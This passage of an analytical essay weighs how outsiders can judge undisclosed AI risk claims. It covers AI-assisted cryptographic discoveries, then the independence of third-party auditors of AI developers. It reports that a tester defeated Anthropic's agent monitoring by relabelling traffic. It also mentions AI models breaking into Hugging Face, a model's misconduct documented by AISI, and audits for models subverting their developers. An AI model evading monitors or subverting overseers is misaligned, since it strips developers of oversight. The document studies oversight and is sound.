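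Cryptographers can similarly show that they have a valid mathematical proof without revealing it. In principle, a developer could use this method to convince outsiders that it had proved a certain code was weak. The statement being proved would have to be public, though, so attackers would learn which code to study. The developer could make the statement less specific by proving only that at least one of ten codes was weak. But building such a proof for a long and complicated attack would take a lot of work, and it might still cause a panic about all ten.

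A developer whose attack works in practice has a simpler option. Independent cryptographers could create a public key whose matching private key nobody knows, and the developer could try to find the private key. Anyone could check the result in a fraction of a second without learning how the developer found it.

This only works if the attack is practical, and many celebrated attacks aren't. While rumours about AI and encryption were spreading in November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026) that even a result that stuns cryptographers can be very different from one that breaks real traffic. For example, the best published attack by ordinary computers on a common kind of encryption, the 256-bit elliptic curve, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. A new attack that needed only 2¹⁰⁰ would be about 270 million times faster, which would rightly astonish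 cryptographers, but a machine doing a billion billion operations a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. The developer could demonstrate the method on shorter keys, but a reader who heard only that the encryption was "broken" would wrongly conclude that the attack was practical.

### The lattice results

Lattice cryptography relies on how hard it is to find the point nearest to a given position in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could break much of the older encryption that the internet still uses. The American standards agency, NIST, chose two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, to protect data from such computers, an approach called post-quantum cryptography.

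*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave drafts of four papers to independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16 and published the papers on November 30. One described a quantum algorithm that an unreleased Claude model had produced for attacking structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower but give an attacker fewer patterns to exploit.

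The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that reviews new attacks on encryption, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. It found that the algorithm needs vastly more computation against the current standards than existing attacks do, and those already need far more than anyone has. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the two standards.

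An attack can be both a real advance and useless because the advance is in how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. As an invented example, if n is the size of each structured part of the lattice, suppose the old attack takes 2 to the power n/2 steps and the new one takes n to the power 10 log₂ n. The new attack is far faster at n = 4,096, where it takes 2¹⁴⁴⁰ steps instead of 2²⁰⁴⁸, but far slower at n = 256, where it takes 2⁶⁴⁰ instead of 2¹²⁸. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get their extra strength from using more parts, so they never reach the sizes where the new attack would be faster.

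CIRG expected others to improve the attack in the near future, but it couldn't say whether the improvements would ever threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, reached much the same view in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. He advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while changing keys in a hurry was more likely to expose their data. He expected a full assessment to take weeks or months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

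Experts accepted the mathematics and judged the danger remote. This matched Anthropic's own statement that the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems and only lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. The alarm came mostly from rumours. Two days earlier, The Guardian had reported talk that AI companies were withholding discoveries that could upend internet security.

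CIRG was also somewhat reassured by Anthropic's statement that it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. The value of this negative result depends on how hard the model searched. CIRG evidently recognized this, because it asked AI companies to report what they had attempted, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each.

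### Who formed the review group

It isn't clear who founded CIRG or whether anyone funds it. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group, then wrote that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". At the end of November, CIRG's website listed 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, and said that they served in a personal capacity. It didn't name a founder or funder, or explain how the group chooses what to review or whether it has any formal authority.

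Anthropic had sent the lattice papers to several members before the group was public, so the company had at least some influence over who saw them first. Some members also had a stake in the answer. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research, for example, helped design both standards, so he had a reason to hope they were safe, although few people would be better at checking.

None of this weakens the lattice assessment much, because the papers are public. Any cryptographer who thought CIRG had been too relaxed could say so and cite the relevant page. If the same 21 people had reviewed a secret attack, outsiders would have had to rely on their judgement and independence, and the unanswered questions about the group's origins would have mattered much more.

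Openness worked even better in July 2026, when Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. CyberScoop reported that an AI model working with a human researcher found a mathematical shortcut that halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so publishing the attack put no one at risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had good reason to defend their own work, so their withdrawal is strong evidence that the attack was correct and serious.

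### What officials and companies said in December

The discoveries that the American agencies announced on December 2 are separate from the lattice papers, though news reports often treated them as the same. The announcement came from the cybersecurity agency CISA, the White House's cyber office, and the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The agencies wrote that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. They reached this assessment in consultation with the companies that made the discoveries.

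The agencies' sentence rules out less than it seems to. It would still be true if a weakness could expose a few valuable targets tomorrow, because that would not be widespread, or if one could expose everybody in five years, because that would not be immediate.

On the same day, the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Apple and Google, backed the government's call. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

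Britain's NCSC confirmed the next day that the matter was separate from the lattice papers. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. He said there was no immediate threat and that he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

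In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the new post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, rather than in several years' time.

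The companies offered no hash commitment, formal proof or solved challenge. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries only weaken the affected encryption or break it completely.

### The argument over withholding the details

Christopher Soghoian (2026), who works on privacy and security, criticised officials' handling of the matter in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. He complained that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian encryption standards, had said very little. NIST published one statement, late on December 3, and did not link to it from its home page. In the statement, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, which seems to mean the lattice papers. NIST named no affected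 algorithms and did not appear to address the secret discoveries.

As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and would lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. Most academic cryptographers had stayed quiet, which left the public with only the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, and hints on social media. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been told about something important. He advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two methods that most older encryption on the web relies on. Shostack (2026) noted in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* that Prince then backed off and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines.

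Soghoian fears that organisations will panic and replace their encryption too quickly. He compares this to fixing the Y2K bug without the years of planning and testing that went into it. A rushed change costs more and can take important systems down.

He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept quiet to exploit them. If it did, an earlier warning could have given everyone time for an orderly move. There is no public evidence that it did. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new doesn't settle the question. The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner, so a British official could call it new in good faith even if the NSA had kept an earlier discovery secret.

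The method may be withheld for serious reasons. Maintainers can often fix a programming mistake within days, but the only real remedy for a weakness in the mathematics is to replace the encryption wherever people use it. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Replacing the encryption won't protect messages that have already been copied, so every extra month of secrecy helps to protect them.

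Even the name of the algorithm could help an attacker. Mathematicians can spend years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution, and being told that it has one is a strong reason to keep going. Most organisations also don't need the name to start work, because the recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography whichever older algorithm is vulnerable.

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the best argument against relying on secrecy for long. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that stress-testing cryptography makes it stronger. That supports looking for weaknesses, but it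 doesn't show that the companies should hide the ones they find.

If others will find the weaknesses soon, secrecy gives organisations only a little time, and they may need much more. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 to move the key exchanges of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. NIST has promised a faster timetable, but a weakness that two companies have already found seems very unlikely to stay secret for even half that long.

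Withholding the method is therefore easy to defend, and withholding the name of the algorithm is defensible for a while. It is harder to see what attackers would gain from a rough statement of severity, such as that the attack needs a quantum computer or would cost a government more than a billion dollars per key. Officials may have a reason to keep even that secret, but it would be very useful to an organisation deciding how quickly to replace a thousand systems.

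### What separate discovery and official backing show

The companies very likely found something real. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could check the work, and it has no AI model to sell. It already wanted organisations to move faster, so it had some reason to welcome bad news. But it would have been foolish to invent a discovery that two companies and a foreign government then had to vouch for.

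Whitehouse's confirmation adds less than it seems to. If British mathematicians checked the work themselves, their agreement is strong new evidence. If the NCSC was passing on what the Americans had told it, anyone who already believed the NSA learns almost nothing from it. Whitehouse didn't make clear which had happened, and he referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The eight technology companies had endorsed a recommendation to change encryption, which they could sensibly do without seeing any of the evidence.

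The official backing is much weaker evidence about the discoveries' severity than about their existence. The agencies consulted the companies about severity, so their reassurance partly repeats the companies' own. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, but the details of the discoveries they were discussing remained secret.

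The companies' joint statement that they found the weaknesses separately is consistent with their having found either the same weakness or different ones. If they found the same one, each has replicated the other's work, and a third laboratory could probably do it too. If they found different ones, neither has confirmed the other's finding, although two successes would suggest that such weaknesses are fairly common or that the models are very good at finding them. Outsiders have only the companies' word that they worked separately, and the companies, though rivals, both have an interest in people believing that AI is powerful.

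Hash commitments would have helped here. If each company had published a hash of a dated report in, say, October, the public could eventually have compared the two reports to see whether they described the same weakness. The hashes would have shown that neither company wrote its report after reading the other's announcement, though they couldn't have ruled out conversations between the companies' employees.

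The wording also leaves open how much of the work the models did. The companies wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing the models, whereas Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, described the models as having found them. The companies' statement would be true if an expert got a useful calculation from a model, or if a model made the whole discovery overnight. The difference matters a lot for judging what a less expert attacker could do with the same model.

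### What the move to new encryption shows

The companies' plan to change their own encryption by mid-2027 is a better sign of what they believe than anything they wrote. Replacing encryption throughout a large company takes skilled staff away from other work and risks breaking existing systems. A worried company would accept that disruption to get the protection, but a company that knew its discovery was trivial would have little to gain.

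Both companies had to make the move eventually because of quantum computers, though, so the only extra cost is that of doing it a few years sooner. They may also be doing it to win government customers, or to avoid looking silly by urging everyone else to hurry while taking their own time. So far they have only announced it. By July 2027, outsiders should be able to check at least part of the promise, because they can see which encryption a public website uses.

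The companies' dates suggest they believe that somebody might have a usable attack within a few years, or that secrets stolen now would still be valuable by then. Waiting until the first half of 2027 would be reckless if they thought someone could already exploit the weaknesses on a large scale, and they could have kept to their old schedule if they expected the weaknesses to remain theoretical for ten years. This inference about what the companies expect isn't evidence that they are right.

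### Guesses about which algorithms are affected

Most public speculation has centred on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic and many cryptocurrencies. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred from the NSA's guidance that these curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might be acceptable as a stopgap.

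But the NSA's guidance might have looked much the same even if the curves were sound. Matishak and Martin reported that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them. They also reported that these methods were not approved for national security systems to begin with. An agency simply enforcing its old rules more strictly would have produced a similar list, so the guidance supports Valsorda's inference only to the extent that its emphasis and timing are unusual.

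As a second clue, Soghoian reported that Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Valsorda had published his inference the day before Schneier's post, so the source may have been partly repeating it. Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but he may have been urging caution rather than describing the discovery.

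The clues make elliptic curves the best guess and make it prudent to replace them early, but they don't establish that anyone can read the traffic that those curves protect. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the move to new encryption was a strategic priority, not an emergency. He may be right, but he didn't say what he based this on.

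## How the choice, payment and terms of testers affect their reports

Outsiders who can't see the evidence behind a risk claim have to rely on people who can. In most outside tests of AI models, the developer picks the testers, decides what they may examine, and has some say over what they publish. These conditions can make a report misleading even if everyone involved is honest. The best measurement of their effect comes from another industry, where many of the testers were dishonest.

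### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have a private firm audit their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had other technicians remeasure a random sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

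Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Under the old system, a clean audit was very weak evidence that a factory was within the limit. Auditors gave 93% of factories a clean report, but only 41% were within the limit. Even if auditors never failed a factory that was within the limit, a clean report raised the chance that a factory was within it only from 41% to 44%. If the new system had removed 80% of the false clean reports, that chance would have been about 80%.

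Some firms in Gujarat audited factories under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors. It didn't come from better access either, because auditors could already take measurements at the chimney. Much of the argument about AI testing in late 2026 has been about access, but the Gujarat audits show that an auditor with full access can still report what the client wants.

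The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody knows which change had the most effect. The repeat checks may also be hard to copy in AI testing. A second technician can measure the same chimney a few days later, but two competent teams might read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was scheming.

### Certificates that carry no information

A tester can also be honest yet tell the public almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors that learns each product's quality, decides in advance how much to reveal, and charges sellers a fee.

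Suppose quality is evenly spread between 0 and 100, and buyers pay whatever they expect a product to be worth. If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 25. A seller whose product is worth 50 then keeps 25 after the fee. Without a certificate, the product would also sell for 25, the average value of uncertified products. Only sellers with products worth more than 50 therefore buy certificates, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

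Now suppose the certifier publishes only that it has examined a product. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Certified products are worth 50 on average and sell for 50, so the certifier can charge every seller almost 50. It makes four times as much money by revealing nothing about quality.

The buyers don't overpay on average, but they can't tell a good product from a bad one. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure. This is less reassuring if sellers can approach several certifiers and publish only the best result. As the earlier example of five testers showed, that can make a favourable report nearly useless as evidence.

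This model is more relevant to the commercial auditors that new laws may bring into the field than to AISI or METR, which aren't trying to maximise profit. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Developers therefore hire their own auditors, as the factories did. A developer that only wants to say it was "independently audited" will prefer a firm that asks few questions, and the law's effect will depend on how much the auditor has to publish.

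### Who picks the tester, and when

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry group, wrote that developers may engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it also lets a developer commission a review only when it expects a good result.

The developer usually chooses the question too. The Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which outsiders check how a developer did its own tests, from robustness assessments, in which they apply independent methods. OpenAI chose confirmation for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It had retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders to review the experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company chose this approach because few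 organisations outside the big laboratories have the equipment to run such experiments themselves.

The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published the recommendations it rejected, with its reasons. More developers should run reviews this way. But although the reviewers could criticise the experiments, they couldn't find out what different ones would have shown.

A developer may also have a say in who carries out an assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which this non-profit laboratory will work inside the company. Each member of the team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people who will see its secrets, but a developer could use the same right to keep out someone who asked awkward questions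 at the last assessment. Outsiders would have trouble telling why a person had been rejected.

Few people are qualified to test AI models, and they move between testers and developers. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and later worked at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning to OpenAI. If Apollo or AISI could employ only people with no connection to any developer, they would lose much of their expertise. Other industries manage such conflicts of interest with cooling-off periods. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

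Random assignment would go further. A neutral body could keep a list of approved testers, remove any with a serious conflict of interest, and pick one at random. Few organisations are qualified, so the pool would be small, but even a random choice between two would stop the developer from always getting its favourite.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for its models, and some decline it. The company says payment never depends on the results. That rule prevents direct rewards for favorable findings, but testers who want another contract may still have a reason to please the company.

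Testers who refuse money can still be influenced by their dependence on developers. Transluce is taking no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and workspace. An organisation that exists to study the most advanced models also needs access to them, which only a handful of companies can give and the developer can usually withdraw.

Of the four groups that OpenAI chose for its first embedded assessments, Goodfire is the hardest to regard as independent. It studies the internal workings of models, and its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its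 independence, but readers of its findings should still know about OpenAI's interest in buying it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside testing, wants evaluators to avoid payments that depend on the outcome and significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Under the Gujarat method, every developer would pay into a fund and someone else would hire the testers. The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed could do this. The fund would remove the financial tie, but the developer would still control access to its models unless a law or contract prevented it.

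### The first assessments from inside

Most testers have worked from outside the company, sending requests to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach misses dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model.

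In an embedded assessment, outsiders instead work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR did the first in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitoring skipped it.

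METR described this flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with ordinary customer access could have worked for a year without finding it, which is strong evidence that embedding testers is useful. The discovery is also evidence that Anthropic's staff had missed something important in a system they relied on.

The second assessment followed the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions about earlier versions of their report. They also asked for a more complete set of transcripts, which they evidently needed. But they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that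 they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September both companies promised outside testers more access. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to giving an outside team ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI on September 12. Ongoing access matters because a company's systems change every week, and testers who visit for three weeks can only describe the systems as they were during those weeks.

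OpenAI's actual terms were narrower. On November 16 it announced assessments by Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, whose six-week assessment was due to start in early December, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It would see a handful of models and selected internal tests, and could ask for more, but OpenAI would decide whether to provide it. METR seems to have got better terms for its first assessment. It can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind.

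In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups of assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

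Both points are fair. A company letting outsiders into its most sensitive systems for the first time has good reason to start small. But Altman had promised something specific, and "employee-like" poorly describes a role in which the company's staff need approval to talk to the tester.

By early December the argument had become public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen also accused Meinke of trying to influence decisions during the talks. Apollo had already said that the pilot fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During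 AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, because OpenAI had described its offer as access for a first stage. Apollo was supposed to assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the company could detect the reasoning behind it. Data from one part of one model's training bear mostly on the first claim, and only for that model. If Apollo gets nothing more, a headline that it "found no evidence of subversion" at OpenAI would be badly misleading.

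Splitting the work among four groups creates a similar problem. Each may do its part well, but all four could miss a fault that involves both training and monitoring, and a reader who sees four favourable reports may assume that somebody looked at the whole.

It is unclear whether Anthropic's ongoing team has started work. Amodei's terms are better than OpenAI's on paper, but so were Altman's.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

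One way to compare these arrangements is with the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026, before the first embedded assessment. The levels describe how confident people can be in an audit's conclusions.

At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Existing practice had gone no further than this level, which the paper recommends as a minimum for advanced AI generally. At the second level, the auditor uses more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust, and examines the company as a whole. The paper recommends that the leading developers move to this level soon. The third and fourth levels need methods that don't yet exist. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

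No current audit can rule out the possibility that the developer hid something important. OpenAI's pilots probably fall between the first two levels. The testers can see a lot of non-public material, but each examines only a small part of the company, and OpenAI decides what else they get.

The levels mostly measure how deep an audit goes. An auditor who depended entirely on the developer's goodwill could examine everything and still write a lenient report, as the Gujarat auditors did. To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues separately want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. This body would check auditors' work roughly as the technicians did when they remeasured the chimneys.

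### Who may edit or delay the report

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its standard contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to submit anything they wanted to publish for written approval. Confidential information included all output from unreleased models and the terms of the contract, so assessors were not allowed to tell readers about those terms without permission.

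Companies have real reasons for wanting some control over outside testing. A report that explained how to get past Anthropic's monitoring before the company had fixed the weakness could help a thief. Outside reviews can also be used in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that accepts one also risks embarrassment that a more secretive competitor avoids.

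Amodei said that Anthropic could redact material that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a similar term. But the evidence for an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive. If Apollo discovered that a training method was teaching models to deceive, OpenAI might let it publish the conclusion but remove the description of the method. Readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust, and if OpenAI disputed it, they could not check who was right.

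METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a different arrangement. METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts could appear, METR wrote the public version. It didn't need their approval for its conclusions. This protects METR's judgement better than letting the companies approve the whole text. But METR didn't mark every place where it had left out supporting context, so readers can't tell which conclusions are missing some of their evidence.

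Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, except that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model. If it found that model to be deceptive, the unredacted findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would see only the results for models already on sale. Transluce is allowed to say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, which might give readers a hint of such a finding.

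Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This could protect OpenAI from gossip, but it could also keep the most useful thing an employee says out of the report. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which is much better for readers than not knowing about the refusal.

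Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own restrictions "meta-transparency". This right is the biggest improvement on the contracts of 2025, and through it the public learned in December that Apollo thought its access was too narrow.

Delaying findings has a weaker effect than deleting them, but it still matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors would give developers time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long given software companies time to do the same, which is clearly right for flaws that criminals could use. The case for delay is weaker when testers find that a model deceives its users, because users might want to know while they are still relying on the model.

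If a developer repairs a fault before the tester's report comes out, the report may correctly include a note that the problem no longer exists. The product is safer, but the fault is still evidence about how the developer works, because its own staff missed it. That is true even if the repair was quick. A developer that replaces its models every few months could also delay a report until hardly anyone uses the model it describes.

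The most severe term is an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication after seeing the findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions such clauses as a way to persuade nervous companies to take part, but warns that they let a developer keep adverse findings from the public. Readers can treat a missing report as bad news only if they know an assessment took place, so the tester should at least announce the assessment when it starts.

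### Being invited back

Suppose a developer starts with ten testers. Five are strict and would report a serious fault 80% of the time, and five are lenient and would report it 20% of the time. All ten test a model that has such a fault, and the developer invites back only those who didn't report it. On average, one strict tester and four lenient ones return. Lenient testers now make up 80% of the pool instead of half, even though no tester has softened a report.

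A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious fault in the next model should now learn less from a clean report. If no tester raises false alarms, a clean report from a random member of the original pool would lower that chance to 33%, while one from a random member of the new pool would lower it only to 40%.

There is no good public evidence that AI developers select testers this way, and METR's experience suggests that they don't always do so. METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring in March, and Anthropic still gave it early access to new models in September. It investigated one of OpenAI's worst incidents in the summer and was among the groups OpenAI chose in November. But dropping METR after either episode would have looked very bad, and a less well-known tester wouldn't have the same protection.

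A tester that hopes to return may also censor itself. Someone who has spent months negotiating access, as Apollo's staff must have, might soften criticism to avoid losing it. Long contracts with fixed terms would reduce this pressure, because the developer couldn't easily end the work after the first bad report. But testers who share an office with the developer's staff for years may start to see things as they do. Rotating the testers, or having their colleagues outside the company review their findings, would reduce that risk.

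The developer's employees also have to be willing to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. Accounts of why the company fired them differ, and people who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral. But if the firings made even some of their colleagues more guarded, assessors will hear less from the staff who know where the problems are, and their reports will lack that information.

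### Bad news as a test of independence

A clean report deserves more weight when its testers have previously published something a developer would rather keep quiet, because they have shown that they are able and willing to do so.

AISI's October 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5's misconduct in the July incident was bad for Anthropic and awkward for AISI, whose own test had reached a member of the public. AISI had some reason to emphasise the model's conduct over its own precautions. But silence would have suited both organisations better, so publishing the report is strong evidence that AISI doesn't simply protect the companies it tests. Anthropic responded publicly and disagreed with AISI over the newer models' better behaviour, which is healthier than issuing a joint statement.

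This check is easy to misuse. Developers can tolerate mild criticism, especially of faults they have already fixed, so a report that includes some may look more independent than it is. The check should count only findings that harmed the developer. A tester that published such a finding may also have since signed a more restrictive contract. AISI has published results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but it may have tested that version before its October report came out, so the results don't show whether the report affected its access.

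### What a report should state

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the methods details an assessment should disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use, how the testers tried to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Disclosing these details would make most published reports easier to interpret.

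It leaves out the relationship between the tester and the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is meant to help with that. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows an expanded version. Whatever standard a tester uses, a reader should be able to find these facts in the report:

- who chose the tester, how many testers the developer approached, and how many finished;
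- who paid, whether in money, computing or access, and what other business the two have with each other;
- which version of the model the tester examined, on what dates, and with which safeguards on;
- what the tester asked to see, what the developer refused, and why;
- who could remove material, what kinds of material they removed, and whether the conclusions depend on it;
- when the developer first saw the findings, and what it changed before publication;
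- whether the developer could have stopped the report from appearing.

Most reports could cover all of this in a page. Hardly any of it would help a hacker or a competitor, so a developer that wants to keep it confidential should have to explain why.
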